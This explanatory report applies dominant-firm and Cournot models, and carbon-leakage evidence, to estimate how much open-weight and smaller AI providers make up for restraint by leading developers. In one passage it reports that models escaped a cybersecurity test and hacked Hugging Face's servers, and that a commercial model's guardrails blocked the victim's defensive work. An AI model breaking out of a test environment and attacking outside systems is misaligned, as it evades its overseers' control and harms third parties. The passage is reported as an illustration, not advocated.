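# How far open-weight and smaller AI providers offset restraint by leading developers

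## What does it mean for restraint to be offset?

A few companies develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In 2026 several of them began to show restraint by limiting access to some models, withholding others and pausing part of their development work. Many other developers offer somewhat less capable models, often at a lower price. When these developers supply what the leading companies hold back, they offset the restraint. The size of the offset affects whether caution by a few companies makes AI safer or only moves customers and progress elsewhere.

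### Leaders and the fringe

A leader is one of the few developers whose best models set the frontier (the highest capability any model has reached) and who can influence market prices. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is a current example. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost of developing a cutting-edge model in the billions of dollars. By its count, only five companies have been able to spend that much, and OpenAI and Anthropic lead the other three.

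The fringe consists of the open-weight and smaller providers, each too small to influence the market price. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. One provider in the fringe is Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup that makes the open-weight model Kimi K3. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, Shepard and Eastland (July 2026) described Kimi K3 as a rival to what Anthropic and OpenAI offer. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls open-weight models a public good as long as they lack dangerous capabilities, because their users pay only for the computing power.

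The word "fringe" comes from economics. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* applies it to open-weight models and notes that a business customer can easily switch from a leader to one of them by changing its configuration. Public debate is more often about China. Chinese developers and the fringe overlap, but the fringe also includes smaller American providers, and a Chinese developer whose models came to set the frontier would be a leader.

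### Three forms of restraint

Capability restraint is a leader's choice to develop, release or serve less capable AI than it could, so limits caused by a shortage don't count. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions the suspicion that the leaders' caution in the summer of 2026 had to do with runaway spending, or that they had run out of computing capacity. If so, some of what looked like restraint was not restraint, though buyers turned away for lack of chips go to the same rivals as those turned away on safety grounds.

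In the mildest form of restraint, a leading developer keeps selling a model but caps its use, admits only selected customers or has the model refuse certain requests. Buyers notice at once and can try another provider the same day.

A leading developer can also withhold a finished model. Its own staff may use it, but nobody outside can buy it or learn from its outputs. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argues that such a delay "isn't pacing", because capabilities grow as fast as before.

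Slowing research is the only form of restraint that delays when the leader itself reaches a capability. ChinaTalk's examples are limits on computing power and on using AI to automate AI research. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), which argued against dismissing the idea out of hand, gives an earlier and broader list that includes slowing progress in general, shifting effort from riskier work to other work, and halting some kinds of work until researchers are highly confident that they are safe.

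People who support "pacing" may mean different things by it. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, backed Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026, but he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from public deployment, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Outsiders may be unable to tell for months whether a company has stopped its research or is only withholding the results. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses how hidden progress affects a game between two AI firms. The longer a firm's internal progress stays hidden, the larger the lead it can build before its rival can respond, and the more it gains by breaking a mutual slowdown.

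### Offset and continuation

The offset rate is the share of a leader's reduction that others make up because of that reduction:

offset rate = (others' supply with the restraint − others' supply without it) ÷ the leader's reduction

Suppose a leader cuts its supply of AI services by 100 units while other providers produce 200. If the others add 30 units in response, the offset rate is 30 percent and total supply falls by 70. If they keep producing 200, the offset rate is zero and total supply falls by 100. Those 200 units are continuation, meaning what others would have done anyway. Continuation limits what restraint can achieve, because the leader can't remove units that others supply, but the restraint did not cause it.

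The formula compares the same period with and without the restraint, so a simple before-and-after count can mislead. If the other providers were growing fast and would have reached 260 units that year anyway, their increase of 60 units after the leader's cut is no evidence of offset. Because nobody can observe the period without the restraint, every estimate of an offset rate includes an estimate of what the other providers would otherwise have done. In a market growing this quickly, the error in that estimate can easily be larger than the effect.

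The rate can also be negative, because some followers depend on the leader's work, for instance through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). If such followers produce only 180 units after the leader holds back, the total falls by 120, more than the leader's own cut, and the offset rate is minus 20 percent.

When a leader slows its research, the same accounting can be done in months. Suppose a leader would reach some capability in January, and its nearest follower would reach it in August without any help. If the leader postpones its work by a year, the capability first exists in August, so the world gets seven months of delay instead of twelve, and continuation accounts for the other five. If the follower sees an opening, works harder and arrives in June, offset removes two more months. If the follower had relied on the leader's models and would need until March of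 the next year without them, the leader still arrives first, and the delay is the full twelve months.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is very pessimistic about advanced AI, gives the bleakest version of the limit set by continuation. In a passage that Grace quotes, he imagines that Google's DeepMind and Anthropic both back off from destroying the world, and Facebook's AI laboratory then destroys it "a year(?) later". Nobody in this scenario speeds up, so the offset is zero, but the restraint delays the destruction by only about a year.

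### Services sold, dates and risk

One act of restraint can have several offset rates, depending on what is measured. For a study of markets, the natural measure is services sold, meaning how much AI work buyers still obtain and from whom. Someone who wants more time for safety research will care about when a capability first exists anywhere. The risk of harm motivates most restraint, and it is the hardest measure to estimate because it depends on who has a capability, what safeguards surround it and how well the rest of the world has prepared.

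An episode from July 2026 shows how far the three can diverge. OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test of their cybersecurity abilities and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. While responding to the attack, Hugging Face asked a leading commercial model for help, but the model's guardrails blocked the work. The company then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*.

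Measured in services, the offset for this job was complete, because the refusal moved all the work from the leader to the fringe. Only the extra use of GLM 5.2 counts as offset, since the model already existed and was itself continuation. The refusal did not delay the date at which the capability first existed, because the commercial provider had built its model long before, so there was no delay to undo.

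The effect on risk is less clear. Cybersecurity guardrails are meant to stop attackers, but here they stopped a victim, so the switch to GLM 5.2 probably reduced risk slightly. An attacker could also switch, though to a somewhat weaker tool. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months on cybersecurity. However, the tool's maker could neither monitor its use nor recall it. How much protection the guardrails still give depends on whether the tool's weakness or its maker's lack of control matters more in a given attack, and one incident is not enough to determine that.

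Fudenberg and Koh define the risk measure exactly, at least for one kind of danger. In their model, the frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, rises at a constant rate that is slower than the fastest rate at which a firm can advance. The risk of disaster is zero while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, the risk is positive and never falls as the gap grows.

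In an invented example, the leader's capability is at 10, its rival's is at 8 and the safety threshold is at 7. A racing firm gains one unit a year, while the safety threshold rises by half a unit. If both firms race for two years, the frontier reaches 12 and the threshold 8, a gap of 4. If the leader pauses while the rival races on, the rival reaches 10 and the gap is only 2. The rival might win every customer the leader turns away during those two years, completely offsetting the leader's restraint in services, but the risk would still fall. From the third year the rival sets the frontier and the gap grows again, but it remains two units smaller than if the leader had never paused. This result assumes that only the most advanced AI system creates danger. The model therefore does not cover a terrorist who needs only last year's capabilities. For that threat, the number of people who have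 a capability matters as much as the highest level reached.

AI can create risk even where there are no sales, and market shares would not reflect that risk. Amodei's main worry about China, set out in his July post on open-weight models, is that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He writes that this danger does not depend on whether the developer publishes the weights or whether American businesses use the model. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models* gives his reason, which is that such a government could train the most dangerous model in secret and give it directly to its army or security services.

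### The call to pace the frontier

These distinctions became pressing in 2026. In July, more than a thousand people in the industry signed a letter asking Washington to help "deliberately pace the frontier". Pethokoukis (2026), in *FP! Week In Review #43*, took it as a sign that the companies recognised a collective action problem, though he did not expect them to act on their own. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments later seek some coordination with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk expressed support, but President Trump did not. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry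 Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* saw an attempt to hold back Chinese development and preserve American dominance. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out voluntary steps by Anthropic and principles for legislation.

The standard objection to restraint is that others will fill the gap. Leavy (2026) makes it in his title, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts much of what people say about the dangers of a Chinese lead but agrees that "the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues". Amodei has long accepted the point. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down "absolutely correct", and his September essay warns that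 not building the technology "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In the interview, he proposed enlarging the American lead through export controls and then using part of it to make AI systems safe. He suggested that developers with a two-year lead might spend six months on this.

Put this way, the objection mostly depends on a Chinese laboratory continuing its work and eventually reaching the same capability, even if it works no faster because an American one has slowed down. Restraint by the leaders then delays a capability only for as long as their lead lasts. The objection also assumes that the same capability is more dangerous in the rival's hands, a judgment about risk that Bauschard finds "more asserted than demonstrated".

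Grace had answered the objection four years earlier, in the form "won't China or Facebook or someone less cautious take over the world?" Her reply begins with the payoffs in an ordinary arms race, where weapons cost one unit to build and the side with more of them takes the other's ten units. Each side then does better to build, whatever the other does. The payoffs change if any building at all carries a 50 percent chance of destroying everything. A side that builds alone can then expect to lose one unit, while neither side loses anything if both abstain. If the other side builds, a side loses six units on average by building and ten by abstaining. Each side therefore does best by doing what the other does, so a leader's restraint may give its rival a reason to hold back too. Grace says she made up the numbers. Her example shows that an arms race is one of several possible situations, but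 it doesn't establish which one the developers are in.

She also argues that even if rivals continue, a delay of a couple of years could be worth having, because safety research goes on in the meantime, relations between governments change, and public opinion can shift quickly. She suspects that people who call a slowdown futile treat any delay that isn't permanent as no delay at all. She concludes tentatively that AI should be slowed, and is firm only that the idea is worth thinking about.

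ChinaTalk's 2026 reply disputes the premise that rivals would keep their speed if leading developers slowed down. It calls the advantage of following close behind a leader "drafting". If drafting is worth about six months of progress to Chinese developers, and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months, the Chinese developers lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, and the balance between the two may hardly change. Mowshowitz (2026) focuses on motive, arguing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to race by racing towards superintelligence itself. Both arguments imply that the offset in research could be small or even negative. ChinaTalk also doubts that sales would be fully offset. It expects restraint to reduce American companies' revenue but does not assume that the lost revenue would go to Chinese companies.

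## How large an offset does the dominant-firm model predict?

When the leaders sell less, the price of AI services tends to rise. Some buyers then use less AI, while other providers sell more. The offset rate depends on how strongly those providers react compared with the buyers. Economists have analysed such markets for more than a century with the dominant-firm model, in which one large seller faces many small ones. The model covers the amount of services sold but not when capabilities appear, and it can measure risk only if every unit of AI use does the same amount of harm.

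### One large seller and many small ones

The dominant-firm model goes back to a 1906 seminar by Karl Forchheimer, according to Schenzler, Siegfried and Thweatt (1992) in *The History of the Static Equilibrium Dominant Firm Price Leadership Model*. Heinrich von Stackelberg completed the mathematics in 1934, though only for a market with two firms. In 1940 George Stigler combined Stackelberg's work with Forchheimer's small rivals and gave the model its textbook form. Von der Fehr (2010), in *Leader, Or Just Dominant?*, adds that Ragnar Frisch lectured on a basically identical model in Oslo as early as 1932 but never presented it to the wider academic community.

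Applying the model to AI means treating the leaders as one seller, although in reality they compete with each other. Each provider in the fringe takes the market price as given and sells every unit that costs it less to produce than the price. A higher price makes further units worthwhile, for example because the provider can now afford to rent more expensive chips. At any given price, buyers want a certain total, the fringe supplies part of it, and the leaders can sell only the rest. This remainder is the residual demand:

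leaders' output = total demand − fringe supply

Kaplow and Shapiro (2007) base their account of market power in *Antitrust* on this equation. They note that it makes no difference whether the large firm cuts output and lets the price rise or raises the price and lets sales fall.

### From a cut in output to an offset rate

The leaders' share of total use, s, and two elasticities determine the offset. The fringe supply elasticity, f, is the percentage rise in the fringe's output when the price rises by one percent. The demand elasticity, d, is the percentage fall in total use for the same price rise.

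Suppose buyers use 1,000 units of AI services a year, 800 from the leaders and 200 from the fringe, so s is 0.8. Suppose also that f is 2 and d is 1. If the price rises by one percent, buyers want 10 fewer units and the fringe offers 4 more. The leaders must therefore have cut their output by 14 units to cause this rise. The fringe replaces 4 of those 14 units, or 29 percent, and total use falls by the other 10.

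The general formula follows in the same way. After a price rise of one percent, total use falls by d percent of the market. The fringe's output rises by f percent, but the fringe is only a part (1 − s) of the market, so its extra output is (1 − s)f percent of the whole. The leaders' cut equals the sum of the two, and the offset rate is the fringe's part of that sum:

offset rate = (1 − s)f ÷ [(1 − s)f + d]

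A larger or more responsive fringe raises the offset, while more elastic demand lowers it. The elasticity d measures how readily buyers use less AI from any provider, not how readily they switch to a cheaper one. After a cut, the price rises until the fringe's extra output and the buyers' reduced use together equal the cut. The fringe therefore has little reason to expand if many buyers drop out at a slightly higher price, but it expands much more if buyers keep using AI at almost any price, because the price then has to rise much further.

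The table shows the effect of cutting 10 units in a market of 1,000.

| Leaders' share (s) | Fringe supply elasticity (f) | Demand elasticity (d) | Price rise | Units the fringe adds | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 0.7% | 2.9 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 0.4% | 1.7 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.06 | 2.2% | 8.7 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5% | 5.0 | 50% |

The first three rows describe the same leaders and the same fringe, so the change in the offset from 17 to 87 percent comes entirely from differences in the buyers. Arguments about restraint therefore need to consider buyers as well as the number and quality of the leaders' rivals.

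The formula holds for small cuts. Larger cuts raise the price further and give the fringe a growing share of the market, so each additional unit the leaders withhold reduces total use by less. If the elasticities in the first row stay constant and the leaders halve their output from 800 to 400 units, the price rises by about 33 percent and the offset rate over the whole cut is 38 percent. If the leaders leave the market altogether, the price rises by 71 percent, the fringe grows from 200 to 585 units, and the offset is 48 percent. Even then, total use falls by 415 units. Rivals never fill the whole gap when each additional unit costs them more to supply and buyers can stop buying, so the existence of willing rivals does not establish the common claim that others will fill it.

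The offset can range from zero to complete, depending on how much the fringe can expand. If the fringe is at full capacity, it can't add output at any price, so f and the offset are both zero. The price rises, the fringe earns more on the same output, and total use falls by the full amount of the leaders' cut. If the fringe can instead expand without limit at constant cost, any price above that cost would bring unlimited supply. The price therefore can't rise, no buyer drops out, and the offset is complete.

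AI has features of both extremes. Once a developer has published a model's weights, another copy costs almost nothing, but running the model takes chips, which can be scarce. In the short run a provider has roughly the chips it has already rented, so f may be close to zero. Over several years firms can build data centres, so f may be large. With s at 0.8 and d at 1, the offset is 9 percent if f is 0.5 and 67 percent if f is 10. The same act of restraint can therefore be offset only slightly in the first few months and mostly offset later.

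### When holding back pays the leaders

A seller that can raise the price by selling less has market power, and it may cut its output simply to earn more. How much it can gain depends on the elasticity of residual demand, meaning the percentage fall in the leaders' own sales when the price rises by one percent. In the first example, the leaders had to give up 14 of their 800 units to raise the price by one percent. That is 1.75 percent of their sales, so the elasticity is 1.75. In general:

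elasticity of residual demand = [d + (1 − s)f] ÷ s

Landes and Posner set out this relation for antitrust purposes in 1981, and Kaplow and Shapiro derive it step by step. If there is no fringe, s is 1 and the elasticity the seller faces is that of total demand. If the seller's share is tiny, the elasticity is very large and the seller has almost no influence on the price. The offset rate also depends on (1 − s)f and d but combines them differently, which matters for the leaders' motives.

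Cutting output enough to raise the price by one percent earns the leaders one percent more on everything they still sell, but they lose the profit on the sales they give up. Suppose that 40 percent of the price is profit over the cost of producing one more unit. Losing 1.75 percent of sales then costs 0.7 percent of revenue, less than the one percent gained, so the cut is profitable. With a margin of 70 percent, the same loss costs 1.2 percent of revenue, and the cut is unprofitable. The break-even margin is 57 percent, which is one divided by 1.75. A profit-maximising seller keeps cutting until its margin equals one divided by the elasticity of residual demand. A small cut beyond that point costs it almost nothing, but a large one is expensive.

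This makes modest restraint hard to interpret. If the leaders' margins are below the dividing line, a joint decision to sell less would raise their profits whether or not it made anyone safer, and a competition authority would have reason to examine it. If their margins are at or above the line, they lose money on each further unit they hold back.

High margins alone do not show that AI developers have excessive market power. Kaplow and Shapiro point out that products with high fixed costs, such as computer software, must sell for more than the cost of one more unit for their makers to survive. The margin must at least equal the share of revenue that goes to fixed costs. An AI developer that spends half its revenue on training models and other fixed costs therefore needs a margin of at least 50 percent to break even. At that margin, it loses at least half the price on every sale it turns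 away.

When demand is less elastic, restraint is more profitable for the leaders, but the fringe offsets more of it. With a demand elasticity d of 2 and the other values as in the first row, the offset is only 17 percent. The elasticity of residual demand is 3, however, so cutting output is profitable only if the leaders' margin is below 33 percent, and restraint soon costs them money. With d at 0.06, the elasticity of residual demand is about 0.58. The leaders' revenue would rise if they sold less, so cutting output would be profitable at any margin, but the fringe would undo 87 percent of the cut.

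That last case can't describe leaders who already act together to maximise their current profits, because they would have raised the price until demand became more elastic. If total demand for AI is that insensitive to price, either competition among the leaders or a decision to sell cheaply now to gain customers for later must be holding the price down.

Von der Fehr also criticises the standard model for assuming that the large firm moves first, foresees how the fringe will respond, and sticks to its decision even when it would prefer to change it afterwards. He thinks this is rarely realistic, especially for prices, which firms can change at any time. *Quantity-setting games with a dominant firm* (2010) partly supports the logic of this criticism, since it obtains Forchheimer's result from a game that assumes the large firm moves first.

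The criticism weakens the predicted offset rate much less than the prediction of what the leaders will do. In von der Fehr's worked example, demand is a straight line and both sides have the same rising costs. With quantities scaled to whole numbers, the large firm and the fringe sell 40 units each if the large firm does not use its market power. If it moves first, it cuts its sales to 30 and the fringe expands to 45. If both sides decide at the same time, it cuts to 24 and the fringe expands to 48. The fringe replaces exactly half of the cut in both cases, 5 of 10 units in the first and 8 of 16 in the second. When leaders hold back for safety, the model does not determine the size of the cut anyway, and the offset formula requires only that buyers and the fringe respond to the price.

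### Estimates from carbon markets

No comparable measurements exist for restraint in AI, but climate economists have studied the same problem for decades. When one country restricts greenhouse gas emissions, its factories may lose business to factories in countries that don't, and emissions there rise. Economists call this carbon leakage. The leakage rate is the increase in emissions elsewhere divided by the reduction at home. Like the offset rate, it leaves out continuation.

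*Mitigating Emissions Leakage in Incomplete Carbon Markets* (Fowlie and Reguant, 2020) splits leakage into two parts: the "market transfer rate" and the amount that foreign producers emit per unit of output. The market transfer rate is the change in foreign production per unit change in domestic production caused by the policy, which is the same as the offset rate. If foreign factories replace 30 percent of the lost output and emit twice as much per unit, their added emissions equal 60 percent of those avoided at home.

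Oil that producers leave in the ground is the closest parallel to a leader that withholds AI services, because both restrict supply directly. The Ivey Energy Centre describes a mechanism that fits the dominant-firm model, in which retiring reserves raises the price and the higher price brings in oil that would otherwise have been too expensive to extract. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, estimate that each barrel withheld reduces emissions by about 40 to 50 percent of that barrel's own emissions. This is not a pure offset rate, since it also depends on how much the withheld oil pollutes compared with the oil that replaces it. Still, it suggests that withholding supply in a global market with many other producers can have roughly half the effect it appears to have.

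Most other estimates concern carbon prices, which raise the costs of factories in one place. Many come from computable general equilibrium models, which simulate whole economies that trade with each other. Fowlie and Reguant report that most of these studies put leakage between 10 and 30 percent, although one predicted more than 100 percent, meaning the policy would increase global emissions. Estimates from models of single industries vary even more. In the United States they run from almost nothing for nitrogen fertiliser to 90 percent for electricity, and for cement in Europe they run from 20 to 73 percent.

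Fowlie and Reguant estimated leakage using past changes in American energy prices relative to prices abroad, because higher energy costs resemble a carbon tax for a factory. They measured how each industry's production, imports and exports had responded to these changes, added figures for emissions abroad, and simulated a carbon tax on the whole American economy. Their median estimate of leakage is 46 percent if the government does nothing to prevent it.

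An earlier study by Aldy and Pizer also used energy prices, found very small effects on net imports, and concluded that preventing leakage might not be worth the cost. Fowlie and Reguant also find very small effects on net imports, but their leakage rate is high because it is a ratio, and a small increase abroad can be a large share of a small reduction at home. Offset can be missed in AI sales figures for the same reason. If the leaders hold back one percent of their output and the fringe replaces half of that, the fringe's revenue will hardly change.

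Studies of the actual effects of carbon prices have mostly found limited leakage. *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (2026), from the German agency Umweltbundesamt, attributes this to carbon prices that were mostly rather low and to the measures governments took to protect exposed industries. It also notes that firms can't easily relocate factories and that many other factors influence where they produce. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, an OECD working paper on manufacturing in many countries, gives a median leakage rate of around 3 percent. The average is 14 percent because a minority of industries and countries leak far more than the rest. A systematic review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, found evidence of leakage through electricity trade between American states and through investment that moved away from the regulated areas in Europe and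 China. Its findings on trade in goods are mixed.

The dominant-firm formula predicts some of this variation. The review finds lower leakage when a policy covers more of the world's emissions, which corresponds to a larger s. For Denmark, s is small. Almost all the supply that competes with Danish producers lies outside the country, so others have plenty of room to expand. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart, 2020) used a general equilibrium model and found a leakage rate of around 70 percent for an economy-wide Danish carbon tax.

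Much of the variation, however, comes from uncertainty about foreign producers' response, the counterpart of f. Fowlie and Reguant's *Challenges in the Measurement of Leakage Risk* compares two ways of measuring this response industry by industry. For ethyl alcohol, a method based on transport and trade costs gives an elasticity of 14.3, while the middle half of the estimates based on energy costs lies between 2.8 and 5.3. For cement, the trade-cost method gives the wrong sign. The paper also cites simulations in which moderate changes to such elasticities turned leakage from positive to negative. Since two careful methods give such different results for a product as simple as alcohol, a confident figure for f in AI should be treated with caution.

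They also warn that a foreign factory that sells more to the country with the carbon price may be selling less to somebody else, so its total output may hardly change. It would be easy to overlook this kind of shift with AI. A small AI provider that is short of chips could take on customers whom a leader has turned away and delay serving its existing ones. Counting the customers who switched would then suggest a large offset, even though the fringe's total output had barely changed.

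The simple formula also leaves out the effect of input prices, which matters in carbon markets. If a large economy burns less coal and oil, their world price falls, and other countries burn more. In AI, the corresponding inputs are chips and electricity. If a leader cuts its services and gives up its rented chips, chips become cheaper for the fringe, which can then expand even if the price of its own services does not rise. This does not happen if the leader keeps the chips and uses them for safety research. The same limit on sales could therefore cause quite different offsets, depending on what the leader does with the hardware.

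In *Partners, Not Rivals*, Brian Prest argues that if a country reduces only the supply of oil or only the demand for it, it faces the same kind of leakage. Cutting supply raises the price, which attracts other producers, while cutting demand lowers the price, which attracts other consumers. If a country cuts both equally, the price stays the same and the leakage can disappear. In AI, a cut of 100 units by the leaders would cause no offset if something else, such as rules on where businesses may use AI, reduced demand by 100 units at the same time, because the fringe would have no price increase to respond to.

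### Where AI departs from the model

The dominant-firm model assumes that all sellers offer the same product at the same price. This is roughly true of oil, but a leader's newest AI model can do work that no fringe model can do at any price. The offset for such work is zero until the fringe catches up. For routine work, which many models do equally well, the fringe may be able to replace nearly everything the leader withholds. If a cut falls equally on both kinds of work, the overall offset may be about 50 percent, even though it is zero for one kind and nearly complete for the other. Withholding the best model should therefore lead to less offset in services than limiting access to an older one, at least for a time. Kaplow and Shapiro say that the core ideas carry over to products that differ, but the useful measure is then the diversion ratio, which is the share of a provider's lost use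 that goes to a given rival.

The offset rate also depends on the model's assumption of a single price. AI developers often restrain themselves by capping use or turning customers away without changing the price. Customers who keep their access then have no reason to use less, so the whole adjustment falls on those who lose it. Suppose the leaders in the first example withdraw a few units by refusing customers, without regard to how much each one values the service, and prevent resale. Only buyers who deal with the fringe now face a higher price, and the offset rate becomes f ÷ (f + d), which is 67 percent instead of 29. The rate is higher because a price rise removes the least valuable uses of AI first, while refusing customers at random also removes valuable uses, which people will pay the fringe to continue.

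The model also holds each provider's costs and abilities fixed, so only a higher price leads it to produce more. But a fringe that earns more can spend more on training, and a better or cheaper AI model next year would add to the offset in a way that f, measured today, does not capture. The offset can also turn negative if the fringe depends on the leaders' models, although a higher price then makes up for part of its loss. Suppose the leaders in the first example cut 14 units, and losing access to their models makes the fringe supply 7 fewer units at any given price. The price then rises by 1.5 percent, which brings back 6 of the 7 units. The fringe ends up selling one unit less than before the cut, so the offset is minus 7 percent. In climate economics, Fowlie and Reguant similarly mention that a policy at home can lead to new technology that spreads abroad and makes leakage negative.

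The assumption about harm is the hardest to defend. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so economists can calculate total emissions by multiplying each producer's output by its emissions per unit and adding up the results. One could try a similar calculation for AI. If the offset in services is 29 percent and the fringe's services are three and a half times as harmful per unit as the leaders', the fringe replaces all the harm that the leaders' restraint prevented. If they are half as harmful, it replaces only about 14 percent. But the calculation would need the harm from the additional use, which may be far from the average. Fowlie and Reguant make the same point about factories, where the relevant emissions are those of the factories that would expand. Customers whom a leader turns away on safety grounds are probably more dangerous than its typical customer,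 and they may be especially eager to find another provider.

Multiplication doesn't work when harm isn't proportional to use. A million more questions about cooking add nothing to the risk of a biological attack, but a single user with the right model and bad intentions might be enough to cause one. For this kind of danger, all of the risk could return even if the fringe picked up only 29 percent of the sales the leader withheld.

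## How does the offset depend on the number of leaders who hold back?

The dominant-firm model treats the leaders as one seller, but they also compete with each other. If only one of them holds back, the others can take over much of its business, and many customers will prefer them to the fringe because their models are about as capable as its own. The offset therefore depends on how many leaders carry on as before, and it is much smaller if they all hold back together. But a joint pause is harder to arrange and may be illegal in the United States.

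### When some leaders carry on

In 1838, Augustin Cournot published the standard model of competition among a few sellers. In Cournot competition, each firm chooses the output that maximizes its profit, given what the others produce, and the price adjusts until buyers take the total. The market is in equilibrium when no firm could earn more by changing only its own output.

Suppose three leaders sell identical AI services that cost 10 dollars a unit to provide, and the price in dollars is 130 minus the number of units sold. At a price of 10 dollars, buyers would take 120 units. A monopolist would make the most profit by selling half of that, 60 units. If other firms already sell some units, a firm does best to sell half of what remains of the 120. In equilibrium, each of the three leaders sells 30 units, half of the 60 that the other two leave. The price is 40 dollars, and each leader makes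 a profit of 900 dollars.

Now one leader cuts its output from 30 units to 15 for the sake of safety. A single rival would replace half of the cut. Two rivals also react to each other's expansion, so each of them replaces only a third of the cut, or 5 units. In general, if m leaders remain unrestrained:

offset by the other leaders = m ÷ (m + 1)

With two rivals, the offset is two thirds, and total use falls by 5 units out of 90, or about 6 percent. The leader that held back earns 525 dollars instead of 900, a loss of more than 40 percent, while each of its rivals earns 1,225.

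The fringe then replaces part of what is still missing. Call that part L, which was 29 percent in the main example of the dominant-firm model. If one of three leaders withholds 100 units, the other two add 67, so the leaders as a group sell 33 fewer. The fringe makes up 29 percent of those 33 units, and total use falls by 24. If the leaders allow for the fringe's response when they choose their output, the combined formula is:

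offset rate = 1 − (1 − L) ÷ (m + 1)

The table applies it to three kinds of fringe, with supply elasticities of 0.5, 2 and 10, using the values of L from the dominant-firm model.

| Share of the leaders' net cut that the fringe replaces (L) | All leaders hold back (m = 0) | One leader carries on (m = 1) | Two leaders carry on (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 9% | 55% | 70% |
| 29% | 29% | 64% | 76% |
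| 67% | 67% | 83% | 89% |

The fringe makes the most difference when all the leaders hold back. The offset then ranges from 9 to 67 percent, depending on how easily the fringe can expand. If two leaders carry on, the offset is 70 percent even when the fringe can hardly expand. A leader considering holding back alone should therefore worry more about the other leaders than about open-weight models.

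Each leader that joins also reduces total use by more than the one before. Suppose L is 29 percent and each participating leader withholds 100 units. Total use falls by 24 units if one of three leaders takes part, by 71 if two do, and by 214 if all three do. The last leader to join adds so much to the reduction because it switches from expanding to cutting.

All these figures are based on straight-line demand and fringe supply and on constant unit costs for the leaders. Other assumptions can change them a lot. If demand has a constant elasticity of 1 and there is no fringe, two remaining leaders replace only 40 percent of a small cut, and one remaining leader replaces only 25 percent. On such a curve, each extra unit lowers the price more when supply is scarce, so a rival that expands after the cut drives down its own price faster.

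The offset also depends on how the unrestrained leaders compete and whether they have spare chips. If two or more of them undercut each other's prices for identical services and have chips to spare, the price stays at cost and they replace the whole cut. If they are already using all their chips, they can't replace any of it until new data centres open. The Cournot formula gives an offset between these extremes and probably suits a restraint that lasts for years better than one that lasts for months.

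### When a joint cut pays

Leaders that hold back together might earn more or less than before. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1980), in *Losses from Merger*, studied what happens when some firms in a Cournot market start to choose their output jointly. They had mergers and cartels in mind and assumed the firms cared only about profit. They found that such a coalition can easily earn less than its members did when they chose separately.

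The three leaders in the example show why. If two of them set their output jointly, the market has only two independent sellers, and each sells 40 units. The pair cuts its output from 60 units to 40, the third leader expands from 30 to 40, and the price rises to 50 dollars. The pair now earns 1,600 dollars, less than the 1,800 its members earned as rivals, while the outsider's profit rises from 900 dollars to 1,600. If the outsider had stayed at 30 units, the pair would have cut to 45 and earned 2,025 dollars, so the pair is worse off only because the outsider expands.

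With five equal leaders, each sells 20 units and earns 400 dollars. If four of them set their output jointly, they cut it from 80 units to 40, and the fifth doubles its output to 40. The four still earn 1,600 dollars between them, while the fifth earns four times as much as before. Salant and colleagues show that, with straight-line demand and equal constant costs, a joint cut always lowers the participants' combined profit if less than 80 percent of the firms take part. With any number of firms other than five, breaking even takes more than 80 percent. A joint cut by all the firms always raises their profit, so the three leaders together would sell 60 units and earn 3,600 dollars instead of 2,700.

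A price-taking fringe does not change these thresholds if its supply curve is linear, because the residual demand the leaders share is then linear too.

A coalition can lose money in the Cournot model because its members take the outsider's output as given and do not foresee that the outsider will expand. Salant and colleagues acknowledge that economists generally regard this assumption as unrealistic. A coalition that moved first and foresaw the response could never lose, since it could leave its output unchanged. But two of three leaders could not gain either, because their profit is highest at their existing output of 60 units.

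Two leaders that hold back while an equally strong third carries on therefore lose profit by doing so, at least in this model. The result weakens if the outsider's costs rise as it expands or if the two leaders save fixed costs. The fixed-cost exception could matter for AI, because leaders that slow their research save money immediately.

### Whether a coalition would last

Even a profitable joint cut may not last, because a member can often earn more by leaving. If all three leaders hold back, each earns 1,200 dollars, but a leader that then leaves while the other two continue to act jointly earns 1,600. The economist George Stigler described the same difficulty for mergers in 1950. He wrote that the promoter of a merger can expect "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation" from each firm.

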